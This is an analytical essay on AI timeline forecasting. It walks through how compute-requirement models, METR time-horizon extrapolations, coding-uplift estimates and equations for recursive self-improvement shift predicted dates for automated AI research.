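A wider gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation can make full automation come earlier or later. If the forecaster holds the requirement for full automation fixed, a wider gap means that AI reaches 20% automation sooner. The transition takes longer, but full automation comes earlier because AI helps with research for more of the way there. If the forecaster starts from what AI can already do and adds the gap, a wider gap raises the requirement for full automation and delays it.

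Crox took the second course when he updated the model. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and Davidson's figures imply that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more computing power. This put the requirement for full automation at about 2 × 10^32 operations, almost four orders of magnitude below the original 10^36. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data, but the date does not depend heavily on it. Raising the estimate from 1% to 10% would lower the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would bring the date forward by less than a year and a half at the growth rate he used.

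### How faster growth changed the dates

Crox also changed the growth rate. The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data for recent years showed about twelvefold growth.

| Inputs to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original central settings | about 2040 |
| Measured growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
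| Both changes | late 2028 |

Lowering the requirement saves less time once growth is fast, because four orders of magnitude take ten years at the old growth rate but less than four years at the new one. Crox also ran scenarios with other assumptions, and the scenarios had a mean date of 2030. The most aggressive scenario had full automation in 2026, which has not happened.

Cotra's forecast had the same flaw. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares it with later data and finds that she came close on spending and hardware prices. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied. Correcting only her figure for algorithms would have raised the implied growth to about 8.3-fold a year.

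Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years or more, depending on the anchor, because she expected progress on a transformative AI to be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. Even the unadjusted rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been too low. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

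Her uncertainty range did not prevent this error because it covered only the computing requirement, which varied by 22 orders of magnitude, while the rates at which algorithms and hardware prices improved were single values. As a result, the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* had accepted most of the criticisms of the method but defended it as a way to set limits on the date, and it did worst on the early limit.

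The corrected date of around 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe for other reasons, which makes it easy to give the date too much weight. When a model has dozens of adjustable inputs, its maker can reconsider them whenever the answer looks odd and stop when it looks sensible, a worry Alexander raised about Davidson's model in 2023. The measured growth rate is less open to this problem than the 2.5%, because Epoch AI derived it from data about spending, hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI's GATE model, a later economic model that also combines a training requirement with feedback from automation, gives 2034 with its median inputs.

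Fast growth in supply may not last. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that current trends in computing will continue until 2030, but lists factors that could interrupt them, such as investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy. Spending had not slowed by November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although these totals cover much more than single training runs. Crox thought that developers could keep up the current pace only until around 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

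A slowdown of that kind also creates a threshold. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year until 2030 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, a requirement just within reach in 2030 is met that year, but one a thousand times higher is not met until the late 2030s. Without the slowdown, the higher requirement would be met less than three years after 2030.

### Why forecasters turned to capability trends

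Once data on the supply of computing power had improved, the weak point in these forecasts was the estimate of how much AI would require. Estimates based on the brain improve slowly because new AI systems provide little evidence about how many operations a synapse performs or how much of evolution's work a developer must repeat, whereas measurements of what AI can do improve with every new model. Crox's update had already begun to use such measurements, estimating the requirement from the share of research tasks that existing systems could perform.

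*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. The model still includes a compute requirement, but it now comes from extending a performance trend to the level the milestone demands. The forecast therefore depends on how long a time horizon the milestone requires and whether the trend continues at a constant rate or speeds up. The project has since added evidence from AI companies' revenue and from uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up work.

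## Forecasts that depend on the shape of a growth curve

To measure a time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then has an AI attempt them. The AI's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this trend to estimate the 50% and 80% horizons reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The first results, published in March 2025, showed the horizon of the best AI doubling about every seven months since 2019, as METR (2026) noted when it revised the tasks. Growth has since been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months as of November, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours.

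On a logarithmic scale, growth with a constant doubling time is a straight line, while growth with a shrinking doubling time bends upwards. A slight bend is hard to see in a few years of data, but it can move a forecast by decades.

### The doubling ratio

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before it. This q is the doubling ratio. The doublings take T, Tq, Tq² and so on, and the first n of them take a total of

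T × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, the total time for n doublings depends on q. When q is 1, n doublings take nT months. When q is below 1, they take T(1 − q^n) / (1 − q) months. Because q^n approaches zero as n grows, even infinitely many doublings take only T / (1 − q) months. At q = 0.9, that is ten times as long as the first doubling.

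At 2,000 hours a year, 100 working years is 200,000 hours. A horizon of 27 hours would have to grow by a factor of about 7,400 to reach that length, which is 12.9 doublings. With T = 3.6 months, this would take about 27 months at q = 0.9, 46 months at q = 1 and 87 months at q = 1.1. The table gives the same calculation for other horizons.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 27 hours | Months at q = 0.9 | Months at q = 1 | Months at q = 1.1 |
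|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 2.6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 working year | 6.2 | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| 100 working years | 12.9 | 27 | 46 | 87 |
| 10,000 working years | 19.5 | 31 | 70 | 195 |
| Infinite | – | 36 | never | never |

The ratio q hardly matters for a milestone that needs a horizon of one working month, because few doublings remain before that point. Raising q from 0.9 to 1.1 delays a milestone that needs a horizon of 100 working years by five years, and one that needs 10,000 working years by almost 14.

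There is also a threshold at q = 1. The horizon becomes infinite on a definite date if q is below 1, and stays finite forever if q is 1 or more. That date moves continuously later as q approaches 1, from three years away at 0.9 to six years at 0.95 and 30 years at 0.99.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They apply the ratio to calendar time, whereas the AI Futures Project's current model applies it to effective compute, which may not grow at a steady rate.

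### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors had 2027 as a median date, but they considered that year plausible and published a timelines model to show why. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

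One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each put roughly 40% weight on a constant doubling time and about as much on a curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last (q = 0.9). The other method, which they preferred, began with a benchmark forecast and then used the same kind of extrapolation for part of the forecast. Both methods allowed for AI's help with research, which made even the "constant" curve speed up.

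In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long criticism of the model. As titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, showed, the 10% rule gives a horizon after t months of

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − (1 − q)t / T)^(ln 2 / ln q)

where H₀ is the starting horizon. At q = 0.9 the exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. With T = 4.5 months, that happens after 45 months. The starting horizon does not affect this date, because H₀ only multiplies the result.

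A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. Yet the altered simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median was 2035, because some runs used curves without the 10% rule.

The rule also reduces how much disagreements about the milestone's requirements affect the forecast date. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Those figures differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. At a constant doubling time, and without allowing for faster research, Lifland's requirement takes about 28 months longer to reach than Jurkovic's. At q = 0.9 it takes about eight months longer, so the dates alone could hide most of the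 disagreement.

An infinite horizon does not by itself make the curve useless. titotal accepted that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, but objected that the project had little evidence for this shape or for the figure of 10%. The model treated the 10% as exactly known, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the forecast. (Lifland's next version gave it a range.)

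The curve also fit past data poorly. When titotal ran the model backwards, it gave a 2022 AI research speed of about 0.6 times normal, which would mean that the AI tools of the time slowed researchers down. The model's median curves also missed many of METR's earlier horizons.

Curves that fit the data closely can still give very different forecasts. METR had 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. Both fit closely, but one kept the rule of shrinking doubling times, with q at about 0.92, and gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months for that year.

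### The reply and the case for faster doublings

Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project replied that most of the poor fit to the past came from a bug in the code that calculated research speed. Correcting the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. The accelerating curve then fitted past horizons much better, though the project called this luck because it had not checked the fit before publication. The curve with constant doublings fitted worse than before.

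Other corrections, some of them prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, had a larger effect. Together with the bug fix, they moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project considered this a normal amount of revision for a young field and pointed out that 30% was still a substantial chance.

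It agreed that many curves fit the data, but did not accept that it had put too much weight on faster doublings. Lifland now thought the original estimate of about 45% had been too low, and he had two main arguments for this.

He argued first that an AI much more capable than people would outperform them at tasks of every length, and so would have an infinite horizon. If AI can get there with a finite amount of effective compute, successive doublings of the horizon must eventually require less and less of it. This argument depends on how the horizon is defined. METR bases it on how often an AI succeeds, without checking whether a person would have done better. If an AI succeeds less often on longer tasks, as people also do, its horizon can remain finite even when it outperforms every person. The original write-up had acknowledged this problem. The argument also doesn't establish when the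 doublings begin to require less compute. If that happens only after the horizon reaches ten years, it won't affect when AI reaches a one-year horizon.

Lifland also argues that projects lasting months use the same skills again and again, such as dividing the work into parts, noticing mistakes and changing the plan. An AI that has learned these skills well enough for a one-month project may need to learn little more for a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may take new specialised knowledge. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from one month to two takes about 60% as long as going from one day to two.

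titotal doubted that this holds even for people, and doubted it more for language models. These models learn from examples, and the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. An amateur with a tutorial can often do a week's programming job, but a year's job usually needs somebody with years of experience.

The argument from skills gives a reason to think q is below 1 in the range that matters for coding, but no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.95. In the example that starts at 27 hours, reaching 100 working years takes 27 months if q is 0.9 and 35 months if it is 0.95.

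### How remodelling moved the date by years

In December 2025 the project replaced this model with the AI Futures Model. The old model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032. The forecast for full automation of coding moved about three to five years later. Most of that shift came from a change in how the project modelled AI's contribution to research, with smaller gains expected before AI could do all of the coding. New data about AI progress had less effect.

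The forecast therefore moved later even though the project had become more confident that the doublings would speed up. A low q does not guarantee an early date if something else slows progress.

In the new model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and q sets how the amount needed to double the horizon changes with each doubling. If q is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last. Slower growth in investment or chip production would therefore slow the horizon's growth, and help from AI with research would speed it up.

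Suppose, in the earlier example, that effective compute grows at its present rate for a year and at half that rate afterwards. At q = 0.9, the progress that would have taken 27 months takes 41. At q = 1 the time rises from 46 months to 81, and at q = 1.1 from 87 months to 161. The slowdown doubles the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from five years to ten, because when q is high, more of the work remains when the slowdown begins.

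In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa found that changing q alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He did not recommend looking for a better value of q, because he suspected that time horizon is too loosely defined for anyone to establish how its growth changes. He thought that a rough estimate of something closer to the event, such as how much AI speeds up work, would leave a narrower range of dates. His own smaller model does not use time horizons.

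The other horizon parameters also moved the forecast. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, this lower requirement alone makes the forecast about six months earlier. His median moved about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030.

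### Forecasting from coding uplift

By August 2026 the project regarded the reliance on time horizons as a serious weakness. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that disagreements about the shape of the trend could lead to "vastly different predictions". The project therefore gave more weight to coding uplift than to time horizons or AI companies' revenue.

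Programmers who get no help from AI have an uplift of 1, so the amount that AI adds is the uplift minus 1. In the project's simple version of the method, this amount doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. If the uplift is U₀ today and U₁ at the milestone, and the doubling time is D, the wait is

D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The amount of uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

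The evidence for the present uplift was thin and inconsistent. A METR experiment found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees' answers to an internal survey in April 2026 averaged 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

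The doubling time came largely from the same surveys. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 1.25 seven months before they reported 4, so the amount above 1 had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees overstate the amount above 1 by the same factor every time, the estimate of the present level will be wrong but the doubling time will not be affected.

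The following table changes one of Kokotajlo's estimates at a time.

| Assumption | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (q = 0.9) | 18 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last (q = 1.1) | 25 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 40 | 26 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 |
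| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 |

The shape of the curve now makes a difference of seven months instead of years, mainly because so few doublings remain. The choice of requirement also matters less, since raising the required uplift from 20 to 40 adds only one doubling. These are advantages over time horizons, for which the forecasters' requirements have ranged from six weeks to ten years.

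Much of the forecast's remaining sensitivity is now to the present uplift. The wait changes by more than two and a half years between an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as a lower bound, and the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported. The formula also has its own threshold at an uplift of exactly 1, where there is nothing to double and the milestone never arrives. But experiments can measure uplift now, unlike the shape of the horizon trend at 100 working years.

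The full model treats the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve that passes 100%, so the doublings speed up as the milestone approaches. It derives the uplift at the milestone (32 in the median case) instead of taking it as an input. It also keeps the assumptions about the growth of computing power and research.

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it is weaker evidence about coding. Leading companies' revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks. The project extended that trend to the revenue it guessed an AI company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and the share of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

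Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods, based on horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him basically the same date. He had guessed the parameters without first working out what they implied, and took the agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he supplied the guesses for all three methods. The project also acknowledged that it might unconsciously have chosen values that suited its existing views.

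Three months later, a new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research moved the forecast by more than a year. Based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is a stronger effect than a 1.7-fold speedup in coding, which would accelerate only part of the research. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%.

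In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. This milestone is more demanding than an Automated Coder. A company has reached it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November all the project's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

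The estimate behind this change is uncertain. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR thought that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The forecast also depends on the method. When the forecasters kept only the model runs with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they instead assumed a constant exponential trend in the uplift that staff reported, the date was mid 2028.

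### What the newest horizon data can show

The doubling time of 3.6 months is an estimate of T. To estimate q, a forecaster has to know how the doubling time is changing. In the simple formula it changes in a straight line, and after t months the next doubling takes

T − (1 − q)t

A doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to 2.4 months within a year at q = 0.9 and rise to 4.8 months at q = 1.1.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026 it was about 110 days. The fall between 2024 and 2025 would imply a q of about 0.86, and the smaller fall since then a q of at least 0.93. Both values of q are rough, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and the estimates cover periods of different lengths.

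A one-time increase in the rate of progress would produce similar data. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised figures, argued that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. AI companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for this training, but that share cannot keep rising indefinitely. The analysis therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

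Tenfold growth a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the figure for November 2026. By then, growth had neither slowed as expected nor accelerated further. If the pace changed once, around 2024, and has been steady since, the best value of q for the present trend is 1, even though a curve fitted to all the data since 2019 bends upwards.

More data will help only slowly. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon after one year would be about 390 hours at q = 0.9, 270 at q = 1 and 220 at q = 1.1. The highest is less than twice the lowest, and the uncertainty in a single measurement can be much larger than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had succeeded at so many of METR's tasks that few were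 left to show its limit. METR has since added harder tasks, and a trend through many models is more precise than any one point on it.

After two years, the three ratios would give task lengths of about 19 working years, 1.4 working years and seven working months, which would be easy to tell apart. But METR would then need tasks of those lengths, and it cannot time people on a task that takes 19 years. Already, in METR's January 2026 set, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

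Each doubling of an AI's time horizon may also require a different amount of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. An AI could therefore need much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the apparent acceleration around 2024 may have come from AIs crossing this 2-to-30-minute range. That cannot explain the fast growth since early 2025, when the best horizon was already about an hour.

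Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for several kinds of error and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of growth. The analysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for a typical programmer, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the measured one.

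All of this concerns software tasks whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily use reinforcement learning. It warned that progress may not have accelerated elsewhere.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. He used benchmark scores to extend the trend to September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work, so OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes. Some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone to fulfil, which would make AI look worse than it is. Anthropic's models may also be ahead of both companies'.

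If the true starting point is 12 minutes, reaching 100 working years takes about seven more doublings than it does from 27 hours. With the same T of 3.6 months, those extra doublings add five months at q = 0.9, about two years at q = 1, and almost ten years at q = 1.1. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend. Slower growth means a longer T, which would delay the date at every value of q.

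## When AI research would start to speed itself up

The doubling ratio q describes how a growth curve bends, but not why. One possible cause is the feedback described earlier, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. This feedback speeds up progress only if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

### The feedback equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that researchers now apply to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let L be the number of researchers. Then

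growth in A = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Growth is the amount by which A increases per year, and δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 29%.

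Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. The equation becomes

growth in A = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = k A^p, where k = δ C^λ and p = 1 + λ − β

Each doubling of A now also doubles the research workforce. In the example, the larger workforce makes progress 52% faster and the harder ideas make it 29% slower, so the percentage growth rate rises by about 7%.

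The growth rate keeps rising if p is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. This r is called the returns to software research, and it is the efficiency ratio that Tadepalli requires to be above 1. In the example, r is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and p is 1.1.

Here r always means λ/β. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives the equation this way but uses r for the exponent p. The exponent and the ratio λ/β pass 1 together but otherwise have different values. If the exponent is 1.1, the ratio is 1.2, and A and k both start at 1, then A goes to infinity after ten years. A reader who mistook the ratio for the exponent would calculate five years.

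Economists had found a similar effect in models of the whole economy. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), models in which research drives growth generally become explosive once the economy can produce more labour by reinvesting its output, as it could with AI, though automation alone doesn't guarantee this. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that this may not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.7, AI could do all the research and the growth rate would still fall.

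### What the exponent does to a forecast

If A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year, A takes (X^(1−p) − 1) / (1 − p) years to reach X, or ln X years when p is 1.

| Gain in A | Years at p = 0.9 | Years at p = 1 | Years at p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Thousandfold | 10 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Millionfold | 30 | 14 | 7.5 |
| Trillionfold | 148 | 28 | 9.4 |
| Infinite | never | never | 10 |

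Each doubling takes q = 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so q is 0.93 when the exponent p is 1.1 and 1.07 when p is 0.9.

Only the last row changes qualitatively at p = 1. A goes to infinity after 100 years if p is 1.01, but never if p is 0.99. A millionfold gain, however, takes 12.9 years at 1.01 and 14.8 years at 0.99, so whether p is just above or just below 1 makes little difference to a forecast of that gain.

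A forecast with a deadline has its own threshold. A millionfold gain within ten years requires p to be at least about 1.05, while a gain of that size within 20 years requires only about 0.95. If a forecaster's estimate of p has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the chance of the gain is about 5% within ten years and 95% within 20. If new evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find raises the mean to 1.1, the ten-year chance rises from 5% to 95%. Wider uncertainty about p would make this change more gradual, as it did in the first worked example.

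Forecasts of when A becomes infinite are far more fragile. In this example the wait is 1/(p − 1) years. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.2, the median wait is ten years, but the wait has a 5% chance of exceeding 100 years, and its average is infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves that the average is infinite whenever a forecaster gives some weight to values of p just above the threshold. Forecasts of a finite milestone avoid this problem. Under the same uncertainty about p, a millionfold gain would take between 4.7 and 13.8 years.

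Every time in the table is also inversely proportional to the constant k. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) treats the immediate boost from automating research separately from what happens afterwards, and its median guess is that software progress would at first become eight times as fast. With k at 8 and p at 0.9, A grows a millionfold in 3.7 years, even though its growth rate is falling. The same growth takes twice as long with k at 1 and p at 1.1, where the growth rate is rising.

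### Fast progress and self-amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns the difference between speed and feedback into a measure that resembles the reproduction number of a disease. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. In Burtsev's model, AI research amplifies itself if a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development. His reproduction number is

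R = χa / σ

The feedback strength a is how much a gain in AI capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing impeded it. The fraction χ is the part of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate σ is how quickly research becomes less productive as capability advances. If capability is the logarithm of A and the whole gain reaches the next system, a equals λ and σ equals β, so R equals r.

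The speed of progress is not evidence of whether R is above or below 1. More money, staff or computing power can speed up progress without changing R, because research then also reaches the harder problems sooner. Progress can also be slow at first when R is above 1, because amplification starts gradually.

Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which capability runs from 0 today to 1, the limit of the current approach to AI. He places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence, AI far beyond human level, at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to fit expert surveys. Gains take half a year to feed back into research, and the fraction χ rises from a half towards 1 as capability grows. Only the feedback strength differs between the simulations in the table. The highest value of R in each simulation follows from his formulas.

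| Feedback strength a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Raising the feedback strength from 0.5 to 15 cuts the time to AGI by a factor of about five and the time from AGI to superintelligence by a factor of more than 100. Two forecasters could therefore differ by 17 years on when AGI arrives and by half a century on how long superintelligence takes after that. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Burtsev had no direct measurements of the feedback strength or the hardening rate and chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The 72 years without feedback also depend on his placing superintelligence close to the limit, where research is hardest.

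The table shows no abrupt change when R passes 1. Even feedback too weak to amplify itself shortens the second interval by 19 years. At a feedback strength of 3, R is above 1 for a while but falls below it before AGI arrives, and the interval is still only a sixth as long as without feedback.

This gradual start makes the threshold hard to detect. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how many improvements an observer would need to see to tell accelerating progress from steady growth. The test favors the observer, who sees every improvement and knows both the initial pace and how strong any acceleration would be. If each improvement is 5% and p is 1.1, the paper's approximate formula gives about 110 improvements for an error rate of 5%. By then, A in the earlier example would have grown more than 200-fold, and more than four of the ten years before it became infinite would have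 passed.

Measuring one company at a time could also miss the threshold, because improvements spread between companies. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain amplification alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In a simulation by Burtsev, three laboratories that shared their advances freely went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three secretive laboratories took 6.1 years, even though they had stronger internal feedback and the open group put 20% less effort into research.

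### How long each round of improvement takes

In the equation kA^p, feedback is instantaneous, so any gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before the improvement can contribute to research. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether progress can approach infinity at a finite date.

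If the exponent is 2 and A and k both start at 1, A goes to infinity after one year with instantaneous feedback. If each generation instead takes a year and adds A² to A, then A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million at the end of the first five years. A still grows extremely fast, but it is finite on every date because any period contains a finite number of generations, each adding a finite amount.

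A can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it. They fit if each generation takes, say, 10% less time than the last, as with the shrinking doubling times earlier. But if generations take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, with the nth taking 12/n months, their total length grows without limit, and A never becomes infinite. The size of the improvements matters much less. If generation times shrink quickly enough, A becomes infinite even when each generation adds only the same small amount.

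Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. This can't happen when growth follows kA^p, since every exponent above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time, but Ord regards it as the normal case once each generation takes time. He also gives an example with instantaneous feedback, in which growth in A is proportional to A × log A, perhaps because each AI researcher benefits slightly from having more colleagues. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, but A never becomes infinite.

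Even a short delay prevents A from becoming infinite in finite time, however large r is. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* shows this for a version of Jones's equation in which improvements take a fixed time to reach the research workforce. A can still grow very fast, so whether or when a model reaches infinity is a poor guide to danger. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by about r in each period of delay. With r at 1.2 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 11 months, so a hundredfold gain becomes ten-thousandfold after 11 months and a hundred-millionfold after 22.

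Forecasters disagree about how far generation times can fall. Forethought tested a version of its model in which AI companies use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training as research speeds up. This hardly changed the results. If software previously had to double five times for the pace of progress to double, it now had to double six times. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the program that manages its own work, take seconds, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Other loops require months of training or years of building chip factories.

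If generation times have a lower limit, Ord considers it plausible that AI progress would go through four stages. It would start as an exponential at the speed of human research. Its growth rate would then rise as AI shortened each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, progress would settle at a much faster exponential, and it would finally level off as AI approached the limits of its design. A curve fitted during the second stage would reach infinity just before the acceleration ended.

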